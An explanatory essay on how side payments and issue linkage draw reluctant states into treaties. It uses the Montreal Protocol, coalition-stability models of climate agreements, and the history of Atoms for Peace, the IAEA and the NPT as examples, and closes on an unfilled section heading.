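# Side payments and issue linkage used to bring reluctant states into new international regimes

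## What side payments and issue linkage are, and why states stay out of treaties

In June 1990 governments met in London to strengthen the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, said her country would put at least $9 million into a three-year programme to help poorer countries comply, and $15 million if other major consumers of the chemicals joined the treaty. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists 54 parties in attendance and 42 states that had not joined, including China and India.

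The extra $6 million had a condition attached, and the condition was membership. That makes it a side payment: anything of value given to a state so that it joins or stays in an agreement. Money is the obvious form, but technology, a concession or an assurance can do the same work. (Britain presumably had a bookkeeping reason as well, since a treaty with more large consumers in it would need a larger programme.)

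Issue linkage means tying agreement on one issue to agreement on another, so that a state that loses on the first gains on the second. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009), a study of bargaining between states, treats a direct side payment as a particularly simple linkage in which the second "issue" is cash. The two terms overlap because a tariff cut offered in return for joining an environmental treaty both gives a state something of value and links two issues. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori 2004) describes transfers and linkage as probably the most popular strategies that scholars have proposed for building large coalitions.

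A side payment makes joining a treaty worth more, while a threat reduces the value of a state's outside option, which is what it gets if it does not join. The Montreal Protocol used both. Under the text agreed in London, parties had to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from any state outside the treaty as of January 1990, and exports to such states as of January 1993. A government that joined after 1990 may have wanted the money, feared the bans, or both, so it is hard to attribute its decision to the money alone.

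Linkage can be either an offer or a threat. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most of the well-publicised proposals for linkage seemed to come from countries trying to use their power in one area to gain influence in others. They were more interested in linkage that benefits both sides. The two uses can be hard to tell apart. The Nixon administration got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the war. Whether this was an offer depends on what Japan would have received without the link. If the United States would have returned Okinawa anyway, the link was a threat to withhold it.

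Ordinary aid differs from side payments and issue linkage because it does not depend on joining anything. The London text separated the new ozone fund from such aid by requiring that contributions be "additional to other financial transfers", so that donors could not relabel money they were already giving. One delegation wanted special assistance for developing countries still outside the treaty. Without a commitment to join in return, that would have been closer to aid than to a side payment.

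### How a state becomes bound

Inducements matter because no one can legislate for states. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state unless that state consents. The economist Nordhaus (2015) traces this principle to the Treaty of Westphalia of 1648 and concludes that all international agreements are "essentially voluntary". *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that a majority within a country can tax an unwilling minority to pay for clean air, but even a very large majority of countries has no legal means of doing the same to the rest.

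States usually consent to a treaty in steps. Negotiators settle the text, and representatives then sign it. If the signature is subject to ratification, signing does not bind the state to the treaty's terms. The state must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends if it makes clear that it will not become a party. By ratifying, the state declares to the others that it accepts the treaty as binding. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that the gap between signature and ratification gives a government time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty needs.

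A state that did not sign a treaty can join it by accession. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of select depositary terms*, accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but it is open only if the treaty provides for it or all the parties agree to it. Most of the reluctant states in the ozone case would have joined this way.

A treaty binds no state until it enters into force, and its text normally sets when that happens. The London amendment, for example, needed at least twenty ratifications. Some treaties also require that the consenting states include some from a certain category. Any state in that category can then offer consent that the others need, whatever its own stake in the subject. A state that joins later is bound from the date it joins, unless the treaty provides otherwise.

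A state can also leave a treaty after joining. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, points out that a state no longer has to comply once it has given proper notice of withdrawal, so a treaty cannot be enforced against members that are free to leave. The definition of a side payment therefore includes payments for staying in as well as for joining. A state that is paid only once, at ratification, has little reason to remain unless membership has become worthwhile for other reasons.

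The law of treaties also limits how states may obtain another state's consent. A treaty procured by the unlawful threat or use of force is void. If another negotiating state bribes a country's representative, that country may disown its consent. The United Nations convention on the law of treaties has no such rule against paying the state itself, so a government may openly take money for joining. Separately, Barrett thought that the Montreal trade bans might well breach world trade rules, though no country had complained of them when he wrote.

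### Four reasons for staying out

A state may stay out because complying would cost it more than it would gain from the treaty. In London, a delegate from one developing country complained that the country had to turn away potential investors because of the quota on CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and air conditioners. A state in this position would have been better off without the treaty. The remedy is to cover its loss, either by paying the incremental cost (what compliance costs beyond what the state would have spent anyway) or by supplying the substitute technology on good terms.

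Free-riding is a different calculation. A free-rider enjoys the benefits of an agreement without joining it or bearing its costs, and it may want the treaty to succeed. Suppose that ten equal states each consider cutting some pollutant. Each state's cut costs it 10 and brings a benefit of 3 to every one of the ten, itself included. The figures are invented, but the structure is the standard one:

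| | What each cutting state gets | What a state that does not cut gets |
|---|---|---|
| No state cuts | – | 0 |
| Nine cut, one does not | 27 − 10 = 17 | 27 |
| All ten cut | 30 − 10 = 20 | – |

Each state gets 20 if all ten join the treaty and 0 if there is no treaty, so every state gains from it. But a state that stays out while the other nine carry on gets 27, so each would like to be the one that stays out. If the other nine would give up without it, its outside option would be worth 0 and it would join. *A Climate Club Approach to International Agreements* (2015) blames free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, because countries had an incentive to rely on other countries' emission cuts while making few of their own.

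A payment of a little more than 7 would bring the tenth state in, and the other nine could afford it, since its cut is worth 27 to them together. But each of the nine would also be 7 better off outside, and better still if it escaped its share of the payment. Barrett therefore argues that compensating payments alone have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing treaty can sustain. On his reading, the Montreal payments replaced the original problem with that of getting rich countries to pay poor ones. The threat of trade bans kept free-riders in.

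Other modellers are more optimistic about side payments. Dutta and Mateen (2025) built a model of climate agreements in which at most three countries join without transfers. When members can make voluntary payments to non-members, membership rises to half of all countries, and when non-members can pay as well, full participation becomes possible. The model assumes idealised governments, and nobody has tested its results on real ones. Payments seem able to overcome free-riding in principle, but they need something else, usually a penalty or a benefit closed to outsiders, to keep the payers paying.

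Whether a state is a free-rider or a loser also affects how other states can fairly treat it. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable against free-riders but unfair against countries that have no interest in protecting the resource. In his account, the Montreal bans were defensible partly because these countries' compliance costs were paid.

Free-riding can continue even when every state joins a treaty, because negotiators can secure full membership by asking so little of each state that all of them free-ride as members.

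Some governments object to the rules themselves, which they see as unfair or as preserving an advantage that others already have. Another complaint in London was that, under the Protocol, developing countries would have to make and use 70 per cent less of the chemicals than developed countries did. States that had industrialised early would keep the larger allowance, and a grant would not change that. The remedy is to change the rules, for example by adding a later deadline, a separate schedule or a share in what the regulated activity earns.

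India's reaction shows how hard it is to separate this motive from cost. After the meeting adopted the amended Protocol, the Indian representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries, that the new one met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. But the new text contained both revised terms for developing countries and a promise of money, and UNEP's record does not show which persuaded her.

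The remaining reason is distrust of those who run the regime, meaning the rules and bodies through which states govern the subject. Several developing countries in London wanted the parties themselves to control the new fund through an executive committee, while a major potential contributor wanted the World Bank to finance the investments. Both sides had accepted that there would be money but disagreed about who would decide where it went. Negotiators can address this distrust by giving reluctant states a say in decisions, such as seats or a blocking vote, and a way to check that the stronger members keep their side of the bargain. A state that fears for its security may also want assurances about that.

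Money can compensate a state for a loss, and it can at least help with free-riding, but it is a poor answer to unfairness and distrust. A large enough sum might settle these objections too for a while. But an unequal rule remains after the government has spent the grant, and a promise of future payments is worth little to a state that does not trust the people making it. If the payer also controls the fund, a larger fund may make the distrust worse.

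Outsiders struggle to tell the four reasons apart, partly because states have cause to obscure them. A state gains nothing by admitting that it is free-riding, and a complaint of hardship or injustice may bring better terms. More generally, Urpelainen explains that a state whose position is hidden from the other side can exaggerate its resolve to get a better deal, and that sometimes the bargain fails because the other side misjudges that position and offers too little. Most cases also involve more than one reason. A government can think a treaty is costly and unfair and also suspect its sponsors, and an offer that deals with only one of these concerns may not be enough.

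States have offered six kinds of inducements: technology, money, support on another issue, a share of the proceeds from a resource, extra time to comply, and security assurances.

A proposed intergovernmental AI agency, which would set standards for the most advanced AI systems and verify compliance, would face the same problem because it too could bind only states that agreed to join. States without advanced AI might expect it to impose costs on them and keep them behind. A state with frontier laboratories might do better by staying out while its rivals held back.

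## When a payment or a linked deal changes a state's decision

A self-interested state will join a treaty if membership, plus anything other states offer it for joining, is worth at least as much as staying out. This means B − C + T ≥ O, where B is the state's gain from membership, C is its cost of compliance, T is the side payment and O is the value of its outside option. A payment changes the decision only if the state would stay out without it and join with it.

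Suppose that compliance would cost a state 40 and bring it a gain of 15, while staying out would bring it 0. It would lose 25 by joining. Three other states would each gain 30 if it joined, or 90 in total. A total payment of more than 25 and less than 90 leaves all four better off if each of the three pays less than 30. Sælen's *Side-payments* builds the same two limits into simulations of climate clubs, which are small groups of countries that start cutting emissions and try to recruit others. A country joins if the members' gain from its cuts is larger than its own net cost.

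The two limits, 25 and 90, leave 65 to divide, and the joining condition does not determine how it is divided. The new member would accept 25 but has reason to ask for an amount closer to 90, and perhaps to delay joining to get it.

The smallest payment the state will accept rises with what it could earn by staying out. If it could earn 20, perhaps by attracting factories that want to escape the members' rules, it would need at least 45 to join. If it could earn more than 65, it would need more than 90, and no payment could satisfy both sides. A penalty on outsiders lowers the minimum. If staying out costs the state 10, a payment of 15 is enough.

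Each payer would also prefer to leave the bill to the others. If the three split a bill of 25 equally, each pays 8.33 and keeps 21.67 of its gain of 30. If one doesn't pay, it keeps all 30, while the other two pay 12.50 each and still come out ahead. Even a state that paid the whole 25 would be 5 better off. The new member may therefore wait a long time while the payers argue over who pays.

A larger bill can make this easier. If the new member needed 75, two payers could not cover it, because together they gain only 60. All three would have to contribute, and none could drop out without losing the deal. But each would then hold a veto, and a payer that doubts the others will contribute has no reason to pay its own 25. Sælen sees a similar choice among existing members of a climate club, who either all pay nothing or together pay just enough.

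### Trading one issue for another

Linkage can satisfy the joining condition without any money. Suppose that two states, X and Y, are negotiating on two issues:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Issue one | +10 | −4 |
| Issue two | −3 | +8 |
| Both together | +7 | +4 |

Two states can both gain from a package deal on two issues even when one would refuse an agreement on the first issue alone and the other would refuse one on the second alone. Tollison and Willett used the economic theory of exchange to argue that such linkage lets nations complete more mutually beneficial agreements.

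Cash payments could have produced the same combined gain of 11. X could pay Y anything between 4 and 10 to accept issue one, and Y could pay X between 3 and 8 to accept issue two. With linkage, neither government has to ask its taxpayers to fund a foreign one, but governments cannot adjust a linked deal as finely as a payment. If Y's loss on issue one were 9 instead of 4, the linked deal would leave Y with a net loss of 1, and X would have to add a small payment or find a third issue.

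Linkage also raises the transaction costs of negotiating. Carraro and Marchiori report that two early works on the subject, by Tollison and Willett and by Sebenius in 1983, stressed this. If Y's transaction costs, in time and concessions at home, exceed 4, Y is better off with no deal. These costs presumably grow with the number of parties, since each must value both issues and then win approval for the combination.

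A package can turn a supporter into an opponent. A third state, Z, might gain 2 from issue one and lose 6 from issue two. Z would have accepted an agreement on issue one alone, but the package would leave it 4 worse off. If the treaty needs Z's consent, X and Y must give Z at least 4 of their 11.

States can avoid some of this by choosing different partners for different issues. Conconi and Perroni (2000) model this freedom in *Issue Linkage and Issue Tie-in in Multilateral Negotiations* and compare it with a "tie-in", a rule that agreements must span several issues. A tie-in removes the option of joining only the agreement a state likes. Free-riders use that option, so a tie-in may help even where no state loses from the treaty itself.

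### Why transfers hold some coalitions together and not others

The joining condition covers one state at one moment, but a treaty also has to keep its existing members, including those that pay. Economists call a coalition stable if no member would gain by leaving on its own and no outsider would gain by joining. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, explains that most models that use this test also assume that members act together to maximise their combined payoff, while each outsider acts in its own interest.

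In the earlier example of ten identical states, each cut in a pollutant costs the state making it 10 and brings 3 to every state. Three members would not cut, since each cut would cost 10 and bring the three only 9 in total. Four members would, because each cut would bring them 12. Each of the four ends up with 2, and each of the six outsiders with 12. If one member left, the other three would stop cutting and it would get 0. An outsider that joined would get 5 instead of 12. A group of four is therefore stable, and the ten states together get 80 instead of the 200 they would get if all of them cut.

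The four members could afford to pay a fifth state to join. It would need 7 to make up the difference between the 5 it would get as a member and the 12 it gets outside, and its cut would be worth 12 to the four together. If they shared the payment equally, each would have 3.25 instead of 2. But with five members, any one could leave and expect the other four to carry on. The paying members would therefore leave, because they would get 12 outside.

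No other division of the money would help, because transfers inside a coalition don't change its total. The five members have 25 between them, and it would take 60 to give each what it could get by leaving on its own. Weikard and Dellink (2008), in *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations*, state that some set of transfers will keep every member in if, and only if, the coalition's total payoff covers the sum of its members' outside options. Lessmann, Kornek and colleagues (2015), in *The stability and effectiveness of climate coalitions*, call a coalition that meets this condition "potentially internally stable". Such a coalition can still break up if its members divide the money badly.

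Transfers alone do little among identical states. Lessmann and colleagues credit a 1993 paper by Carraro and Siniscalco with finding that stable coalitions are generally small and with recognizing early that transfers could enlarge them.

The result for the ten states would change if the first four bound themselves to stay. They could then pay 7 to each of the other six to join, at a cost of 10.50 per founder, and all ten would cut. Each founder would get 9.50, much more than 2, and each recruit would get 27. But a founder that broke its commitment while the others kept theirs would also get 27, so the arrangement depends on the founders' promise.

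Differences between states can partly replace commitment. Suppose that one rich state gains 60 from every cut and pays 50 for its own, while nine poor states each gain 1 from every cut and pay 20 for their own. The rich state would cut even if no one else did, for a net gain of 10. The poor states would never cut by themselves. If all ten cut, the rich state gains 550 and each poor state loses 10. The rich state can pay each poor state 19, enough to match what that state would get by leaving, and still keep 379. The rich state would not want to leave either, because the poor states would then stop cutting and its net gain would fall back to 10.

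If one of the poor states becomes rich as well, more money is available, but each rich state can leave and let the other pay. The full coalition therefore fails the test, and the eight poor states stay in only if one rich state pays for all of them while the other contributes nothing.

| Coalition (invented figures) | Total payoff | Sum of what members would get by leaving alone | Can transfers hold it together? |
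|---|---|---|---|
| Four of ten identical states | 8 | 0 | Yes |
| Five of ten identical states | 25 | 60 | No |
| All ten identical states | 200 | 270 | No |
| One rich state and nine poor | 460 | 91 | Yes |
| Two rich states and eight poor | 1,020 | 1,172 | No |
| One of those two rich states and the eight poor | 470 | 142 | Yes |

Barrett reached a similar result in 2001 with a model of rich and poor countries. As Sælen summarises it, side payments had virtually no effect when countries were alike but a dramatic effect when they were very different. Under some conditions, the stable coalition contained all of the poor countries and a substantial share of the rich. However, Fujita showed in 2006 that Barrett's equilibrium exists only within a very narrow range of values and that his numerical example is not an equilibrium. Sælen's review of the wider literature still finds broad but not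 unanimous support for the basic pattern.

A state's decision also depends on what it expects to happen if it leaves. Some modellers assume that a single departure dissolves the coalition, which would make full membership easy to sustain in the group of ten. Critics doubt that the other nine would give up their own gains to punish one state for leaving. Weikard and Dellink assume that the rest carry on, and describe this as the pessimistic, or cautious, view.

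### Linking the treaty to a benefit that outsiders can be refused

The package for X and Y solved the problem that each state was worse off under one of the agreements. Preventing free-riding requires a different kind of link. Carraro and Marchiori consider linking an environmental agreement, whose benefits reach everyone, to a research agreement, whose benefits members can keep largely to themselves.

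For the ten identical states, a research agreement worth 8 to each member and nothing to outsiders would be enough to hold the coalition together. A state inside both agreements would have 20 + 8 = 28, and one that left would have 27. If half of the research benefit leaked to outsiders, a state that left would have 27 + 4 = 31 and the coalition would fail. Members must receive at least 7 more from the research than outsiders do, so even a very large benefit would not keep states in if outsiders received it equally.

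In Carraro and Marchiori's model, states first decide by unanimous vote whether to link the environmental and research agreements. The linked agreement has at least as many members as the environmental agreement would have had alone, but no more than the research agreement would have had. The research agreement may therefore lose states that want the technology but will not accept the environmental terms. States vote for the link only if they expect to gain more from wider environmental cooperation than they lose from having fewer members in the research agreement.

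Existing members may also be ambivalent about newcomers. In the research example, members lower their production costs and take market share from outsiders. The gain in market share shrinks as more countries join and disappears once all of them have. Once the group passes a certain size, each new member reduces the research benefit for the others, so they may be happy to exclude a state for its environmental record. In a smaller group, exclusion hurts the existing members, so their threat to exclude a state is less credible.

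In the model, all states are identical and the two benefits are added together. A link is then attractive mainly when it offers a benefit that outsiders cannot share and when extra members of the environmental agreement bring a large gain. The model includes no estimate of how often real governments face those conditions.

### Estimates from climate models

Researchers have quantified these arguments mostly for climate change, where regions differ widely in what they emit and what they stand to lose. Finus reports that in a model with twelve world regions, no coalition was stable when members cut emissions efficiently without transfers. He then tested six rules for sharing the gains. The best rule, which divided them in proportion to current emissions, supported a coalition of the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters. He estimates that this coalition achieved about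 36 per cent of the welfare gain available from full cooperation.

Rules that favoured poorer countries did worse. Sharing by ability to pay produced a stable coalition of only China and India, which achieved about 9 per cent of the possible gain. The poorer regions would have received more, but the richer ones would not have stayed in the coalition to pay for it. Finus notes that this result assumes that governments care only about their own material gains, and that a rich country that valued redistribution for its own sake might behave differently.

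Weikard and Dellink used a refined version of the same model and designed transfers that first gave each member what it could get by leaving, then divided only the surplus among the members. This raised the best result to about 46 per cent of the possible gain, from a coalition of five regions, though some stable coalitions had six.

When the regions could renegotiate once, after 10 or 20 years, all twelve could cooperate in the first period, followed by a coalition of five. Together the two agreements achieved 59 per cent of the possible gain over a century. The later coalition could reserve its surplus for states that had also been members of the first. A state that left early would give up this delayed reward and risk the later outcome that was worst for it. For this to work, governments must believe decades in advance that their successors will carry out the plan.

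Lessmann and colleagues compared five models and found that in most of them stable coalitions with well-designed transfers closed much of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation. Transfers that ignored the incentive to leave were unlikely to help and could do harm. But the models disagreed about which region would suffer most from additional warming. This is a serious weakness because theoretical work they cite suggests that transfers work because regions differ in damage, rather than in the cost of cutting emissions. The case for side payments in climate policy therefore depends heavily on estimates of regional damage, which are the least reliable part of the models.

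Sælen's simulations have more detail on individual countries. They include 141 actors, with the European Union as one, and use real data on income, emissions, population and vulnerability to climate change. Every club member spends 1 per cent of its GDP on cutting emissions. One or more "enthusiastic" founders start the club and then approach outsiders one at a time, beginning with the best value for money. Each recruit receives just enough to cover its net cost. Sælen varied who founded the club, who contributed to the payments, and how many dollars of climate damage the world would avoid for each dollar spent. The results below give the percentage of global emissions that the final club covered:

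| Founders | Benefit of 2 per dollar, founders pay | Benefit of 2, all members pay | Benefit of 3, founders pay | Benefit of 3, all members pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 0 | 48.2 | 99.7 |
| United States | 0 | 0 | 67.2 | 99.7 |
| United States and EU | 0 | 95.3 | 87.0 | 99.7 |
| China, United States and EU | 85.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 | 99.7 |

In the most successful case in the first column, the three founders recruited 85 other countries for $115 billion a year, or 0.26 per cent of the founders' combined GDP. Russia received the most, at $19 billion. Japan would have needed $48 billion and stayed out. Rich countries with low emissions are generally poor value for such a club, because joining costs them a lot and their cuts benefit the others little.

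The differences between countries were essential. With the real data, the least demanding club needed a benefit of 1.8 per dollar to survive. When Sælen made all actors identical, the required benefit rose to 34.

The results for particular countries depended more on the model's assumptions. China could found a club alone at a benefit of 3, but not if damage fell in proportion to GDP. If vulnerable countries bore a larger share of the damage than in Sælen's main assumption, China could still found a club alone, but neither the United States nor the EU could. Some of the payments in the final column go from poorer to richer countries, which Sælen thinks the poorer ones would be unlikely to accept. Ruling out these payments on grounds of fairness reduced the coverage of a club founded by China from nearly all emissions to 47 per cent.

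Sælen assumes away the main difficulty with the payers, which is that they might do better by leaving and letting the others continue. In the model, the founders stay as long as they are better off than with no club at all, like the four committed states in the earlier example. Nothing in it explains why a government would behave this way. Sælen also assumes that members keep their promises after joining and that polluting industry does not move to countries outside the club. The simulations show that a willing payer could afford a large club, but they cannot show that any state would be willing to pay.

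Sælen acknowledges that a club led by China and the United States would have to send money to India, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia. He also cites a warning from David Victor, the political scientist whose proposal inspired the model, that Western governments will be wary of paying to clean up their main economic competitors' energy systems.

Comparisons with actual treaties give some reason for caution about all these models. Finus found that the group of regions that had accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol was unstable under every assumption he tried, even though the group existed. He suggested that it might still break up, and conceded that his model left out much of what influenced governments. Sælen reviewed real climate clubs and found that they had achieved little beyond dialogue, and that scholars had only begun to work out why.

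## Promising technology: Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that countries with nuclear programmes give some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would store the material and supply it for medicine, agriculture and especially electricity in the "power-starved areas of the world". The proposal and the American programme that grew out of it became known as Atoms for Peace.

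Atoms for Peace reversed the United States' policy, in place since 1946, of keeping its nuclear technology even from close allies. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, and other countries were likely to learn how to build reactors with or without American help. By helping them early, the United States could require them to promise to use what they received for peaceful purposes and to let inspectors check.

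Nuclear technology is an awkward side payment because it can help the recipient build the weapons it is being asked to forgo. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1946 American report which found that atomic weapons and civilian nuclear power required the same industry and technology. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. Safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material has gone to weapons, were supposed to make sharing the technology safe.

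### The Agency's Statute

Governments adopted the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it entered into force the following July. Under the Statute, a member can ask the Agency for material, equipment or advice for a civilian project. If the Agency agrees, it gains the right to examine the facility's design, require records and reports, and send inspectors. If the state breaks the terms, the Agency can withdraw its help and demand the return of what it supplied.

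The Agency's inspection rights covered only what it had supplied and anything else that governments asked it to inspect. A state that joined but took no help did not have to accept inspections. The Agency therefore offered technology in return for inspections, one project at a time.

The Statute also offered states that needed no help a seat on the Board of Governors, which runs the Agency between annual conferences. Each year the outgoing Board designates for the next Board the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of uranium. Some qualify on a worldwide comparison and others as the leading state in their region. The general conference of all members elects the rest. Suppliers could therefore be confident of a say in how the Agency used their material. India could also be confident of a say under the regional rule, because it had the most advanced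 programme in South Asia.

India also used its position to bargain over safeguards. Its chief negotiator, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that inspections would fall only on countries that needed assistance, while countries with their own nuclear industries, including those making bombs, would escape them. He objected in particular to a draft clause letting the Agency decide what happened to plutonium produced in projects it assisted. India planned to use plutonium as fuel in later reactors and did not want an international body to control its energy supply.

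The Soviet Union and several developing countries supported India, and the sponsors conceded. Under the final text, a state can keep the plutonium under safeguards for research or for reactors that it already has or is building, and the state names those reactors. The Agency can demand custody only of the excess. India obtained easier terms for the technology already on offer rather than more technology, and these terms weakened control over the material that mattered most for weapons.

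### Reactors by private arrangement

The Agency never became the bank for nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described. Countries with something to supply preferred to deal directly with their customers, because they could then choose whom to help and win business for their own companies. The United States changed its law in 1954 to allow such deals and signed the first agreement with Turkey in 1955. Dozens more followed. Washington provided enriched uranium and offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, and the recipient promised peaceful use and accepted American inspection, which the IAEA later took over in many cases. (The Agency did open a small reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan in 2019, as a last resort for members whose normal supplies fail.)

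Canada, Britain, France and the Soviet Union also supplied technology, and competition between them weakened the conditions each could impose. A buyer that disliked one supplier's inspections could try another. Miller cites Eliza Gheorghe, and Sungyeol Choi and Il Soon Hwang, who argue that such competition sets off a "race to the bottom" in export standards.

### Article IV

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, required much more than the Statute did. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities, including those it developed without help. In return, the five promise to pursue disarmament, and Article IV contains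 a promise about technology.

Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, sets out the text of Article IV and a related clause in Article III. They contain several undertakings of different strength:

| Provision | Who must act | Who benefits | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article IV, first paragraph | No one in particular | All parties | Confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", provided that the state keeps to Articles I and II, which ban the spread of weapons |
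| Article IV, second paragraph, first sentence | All parties | All parties | They "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information |
| Article IV, second paragraph, second sentence | Parties "in a position to do so" | Especially parties without nuclear weapons, with "due consideration" for developing areas | They cooperate in developing peaceful uses further |
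| Article III | Whoever applies the safeguards | All parties subject to inspection | Inspections must avoid hampering economic or technological development |

None of these clauses specifies an amount, a deadline or a technology, or requires any named country to sell anything. Inspectors could check whether a state had kept its promise to give up weapons, but it would be hard to prove that a supplier had failed to "facilitate" an exchange.

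Goodman explains that the vagueness was deliberate. Several countries proposed amendments spelling out rights to fuel technology and obligations to supply nuclear fuel, but the negotiators did not adopt them. The United States, which drafted the treaty with the Soviet Union, said during the negotiations that the article would not override its export laws or compel anyone to provide material. But it told other governments that they could enrich and stockpile uranium if they did so under safeguards. Parties without nuclear weapons therefore kept the freedom to develop the most sensitive technologies themselves but gained no right to buy them.

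The treaty did not reserve nuclear trade for members. A party could sell a reactor to a country outside the treaty if the IAEA inspected that reactor and the material in it. The United States supplied two power reactors to India on this basis in the 1960s, and India could keep its other facilities closed to inspectors. A member that bought the same reactor had to open its whole programme, so some outsiders had better terms on inspection than members did.

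### What the Agency gives, and who pays for it

For most developing countries, the promised technology has come through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. A government proposes a project, the Agency's staff help design it, and the Board approves it. The government usually receives equipment, expert visits and training instead of cash. Much of this help is for uses other than electricity, such as treating cancer with radiation and controlling insect pests by releasing males that radiation has made sterile.

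Members' compulsory dues pay for most of the Agency's inspections, but assistance depends mainly on a voluntary fund. The Agency sets a target for the fund each year and suggests a share for every member. Donors can also pay for particular projects. Projects that have the Board's approval but no funding go on a waiting list under the label "footnote a". The British delegate told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that the number of such projects was growing, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026). Cameroon's delegate asked for funding on a "predictable and assured basis" and wanted donors to stop using their contributions to influence the programme.

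These complaints reflect the payers' problem described earlier, in which each would rather let the others pay. They also show how a voluntary fund can add to distrust, because the recipient has permanently accepted inspections while the donor decides each year whether to pay.

Goodman puts the Agency's annual spending on assistance at $2.5 million in 1968 and $156 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is about 50 per cent above the roughly $104 million that rising prices, population and Agency membership would explain, which leaves about $52 million of real growth. Divided evenly among the treaty's 191 parties, the 2024 spending would come to about $800,000 each, which is useful to a hospital or an agricultural institute but small beside the cost of a power reactor.

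Goodman credits the NPT with part of this growth, because some donors gave extra money to projects in NPT countries to show that membership brought a tangible benefit. The United States and Japan helped launch another fund, the Peaceful Uses Initiative, at the 2010 review conference. But the ordinary programme is also open to IAEA members that have not joined the treaty, including India, Pakistan and Israel, so only the extra money was an inducement to join.

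### Did the technology bring states in?

Goodman counts 31 countries that use nuclear power today, and at least two of them, India and Pakistan, are outside the treaty. At most 29 of the 191 parties, or about 15 per cent, generate nuclear electricity. Expectations for nuclear power were much higher in 1968, so the rest may have joined hoping for reactors they never built. They have also had access to nuclear technology for medicine and agriculture. Still, it is hard to believe that reactors persuaded most members to join.

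A simpler explanation is that most of these states gave up almost nothing by joining. They had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, and they gained if their neighbours renounced one too. Even a modest promise of help would be more than enough to persuade such a state, and it might well have joined without one.

The choice was harder for West Germany, Italy and Japan, which had advanced industries and could have built weapons. They signed the treaty but did not ratify it until 1975 or 1976. One of their concerns was that inspections would expose commercial secrets or put their nuclear companies at a disadvantage, so the promises in Articles III and IV mattered to them mainly as protection against a loss. All three were also American allies. American protection reduced their need for a bomb, and Washington wanted them in the treaty. There is no good way to measure how much Article IV influenced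 their decision, but it seems unlikely that they would have given up nuclear weapons for it without the alliance.

Technology had a clearer effect where a particular sale depended on membership. South Korea signed in 1968 but ratified only in April 1975, when it was buying a power reactor from Canada. Canada insisted on ratification, and the United States also applied pressure. Egypt also signed in 1968 and ratified in 1981, when it wanted to buy power reactors from Western suppliers. Security played a part in both decisions, because South Korea depended on American troops and Egypt had recently made peace with Israel. Construction of Egypt's first nuclear power plant did not begin until 2022, with a Russian supplier.

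Most of the states that stayed out longest had strong security reasons for doing so or objected to the treaty's division between nuclear and other states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. South Africa joined in 1991, after dismantling its weapons. Argentina and Brazil joined later in the decade, after civilian governments had replaced military ones and the two neighbours had agreed to inspect each other. Article IV had offered these countries the same access to peaceful nuclear technology since 1970, so it cannot explain the timing of their decisions. Tighter supplier rules may have contributed to the later decisions by making it harder for states outside the treaty to buy technology.

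### India's test and the suppliers' response

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspections. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. On 18 May 1974, it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

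India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied that it had broken its promise. This claim sounded less strange then than it does now, because some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for mining and digging canals. Article V of the NPT even promised parties without nuclear weapons a share in any such benefits at low cost. But the device worked the same way as a bomb, and Canada ended its nuclear cooperation. The test did not violate the NPT, since India had never joined it.

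The suppliers had given India something they could not take back, in exchange for a promise that was open to interpretation and that no one had the right to check. Inspections would at least have given early warning that the plutonium was going into an explosive, though they might not have stopped a government determined to go ahead.

The main suppliers responded by coordinating their terms of sale. Goodman dates the foundation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to 1974 and its first published guidelines to 1977. The guidelines go further than the NPT. They cover dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and impose stricter controls on enrichment and reprocessing. From 1992 the group also required most buyers to accept safeguards on their entire nuclear programme, so outsiders could no longer get a reactor on easier terms than members. (India itself later obtained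 an exception through its agreement with the United States.)

The new rules gave states more reason to join the NPT by making it worse to stay outside. But they also applied to existing members. A developing state that had given up weapons and accepted full inspections now found some technology harder to buy, partly because of what a non-member had done.

### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

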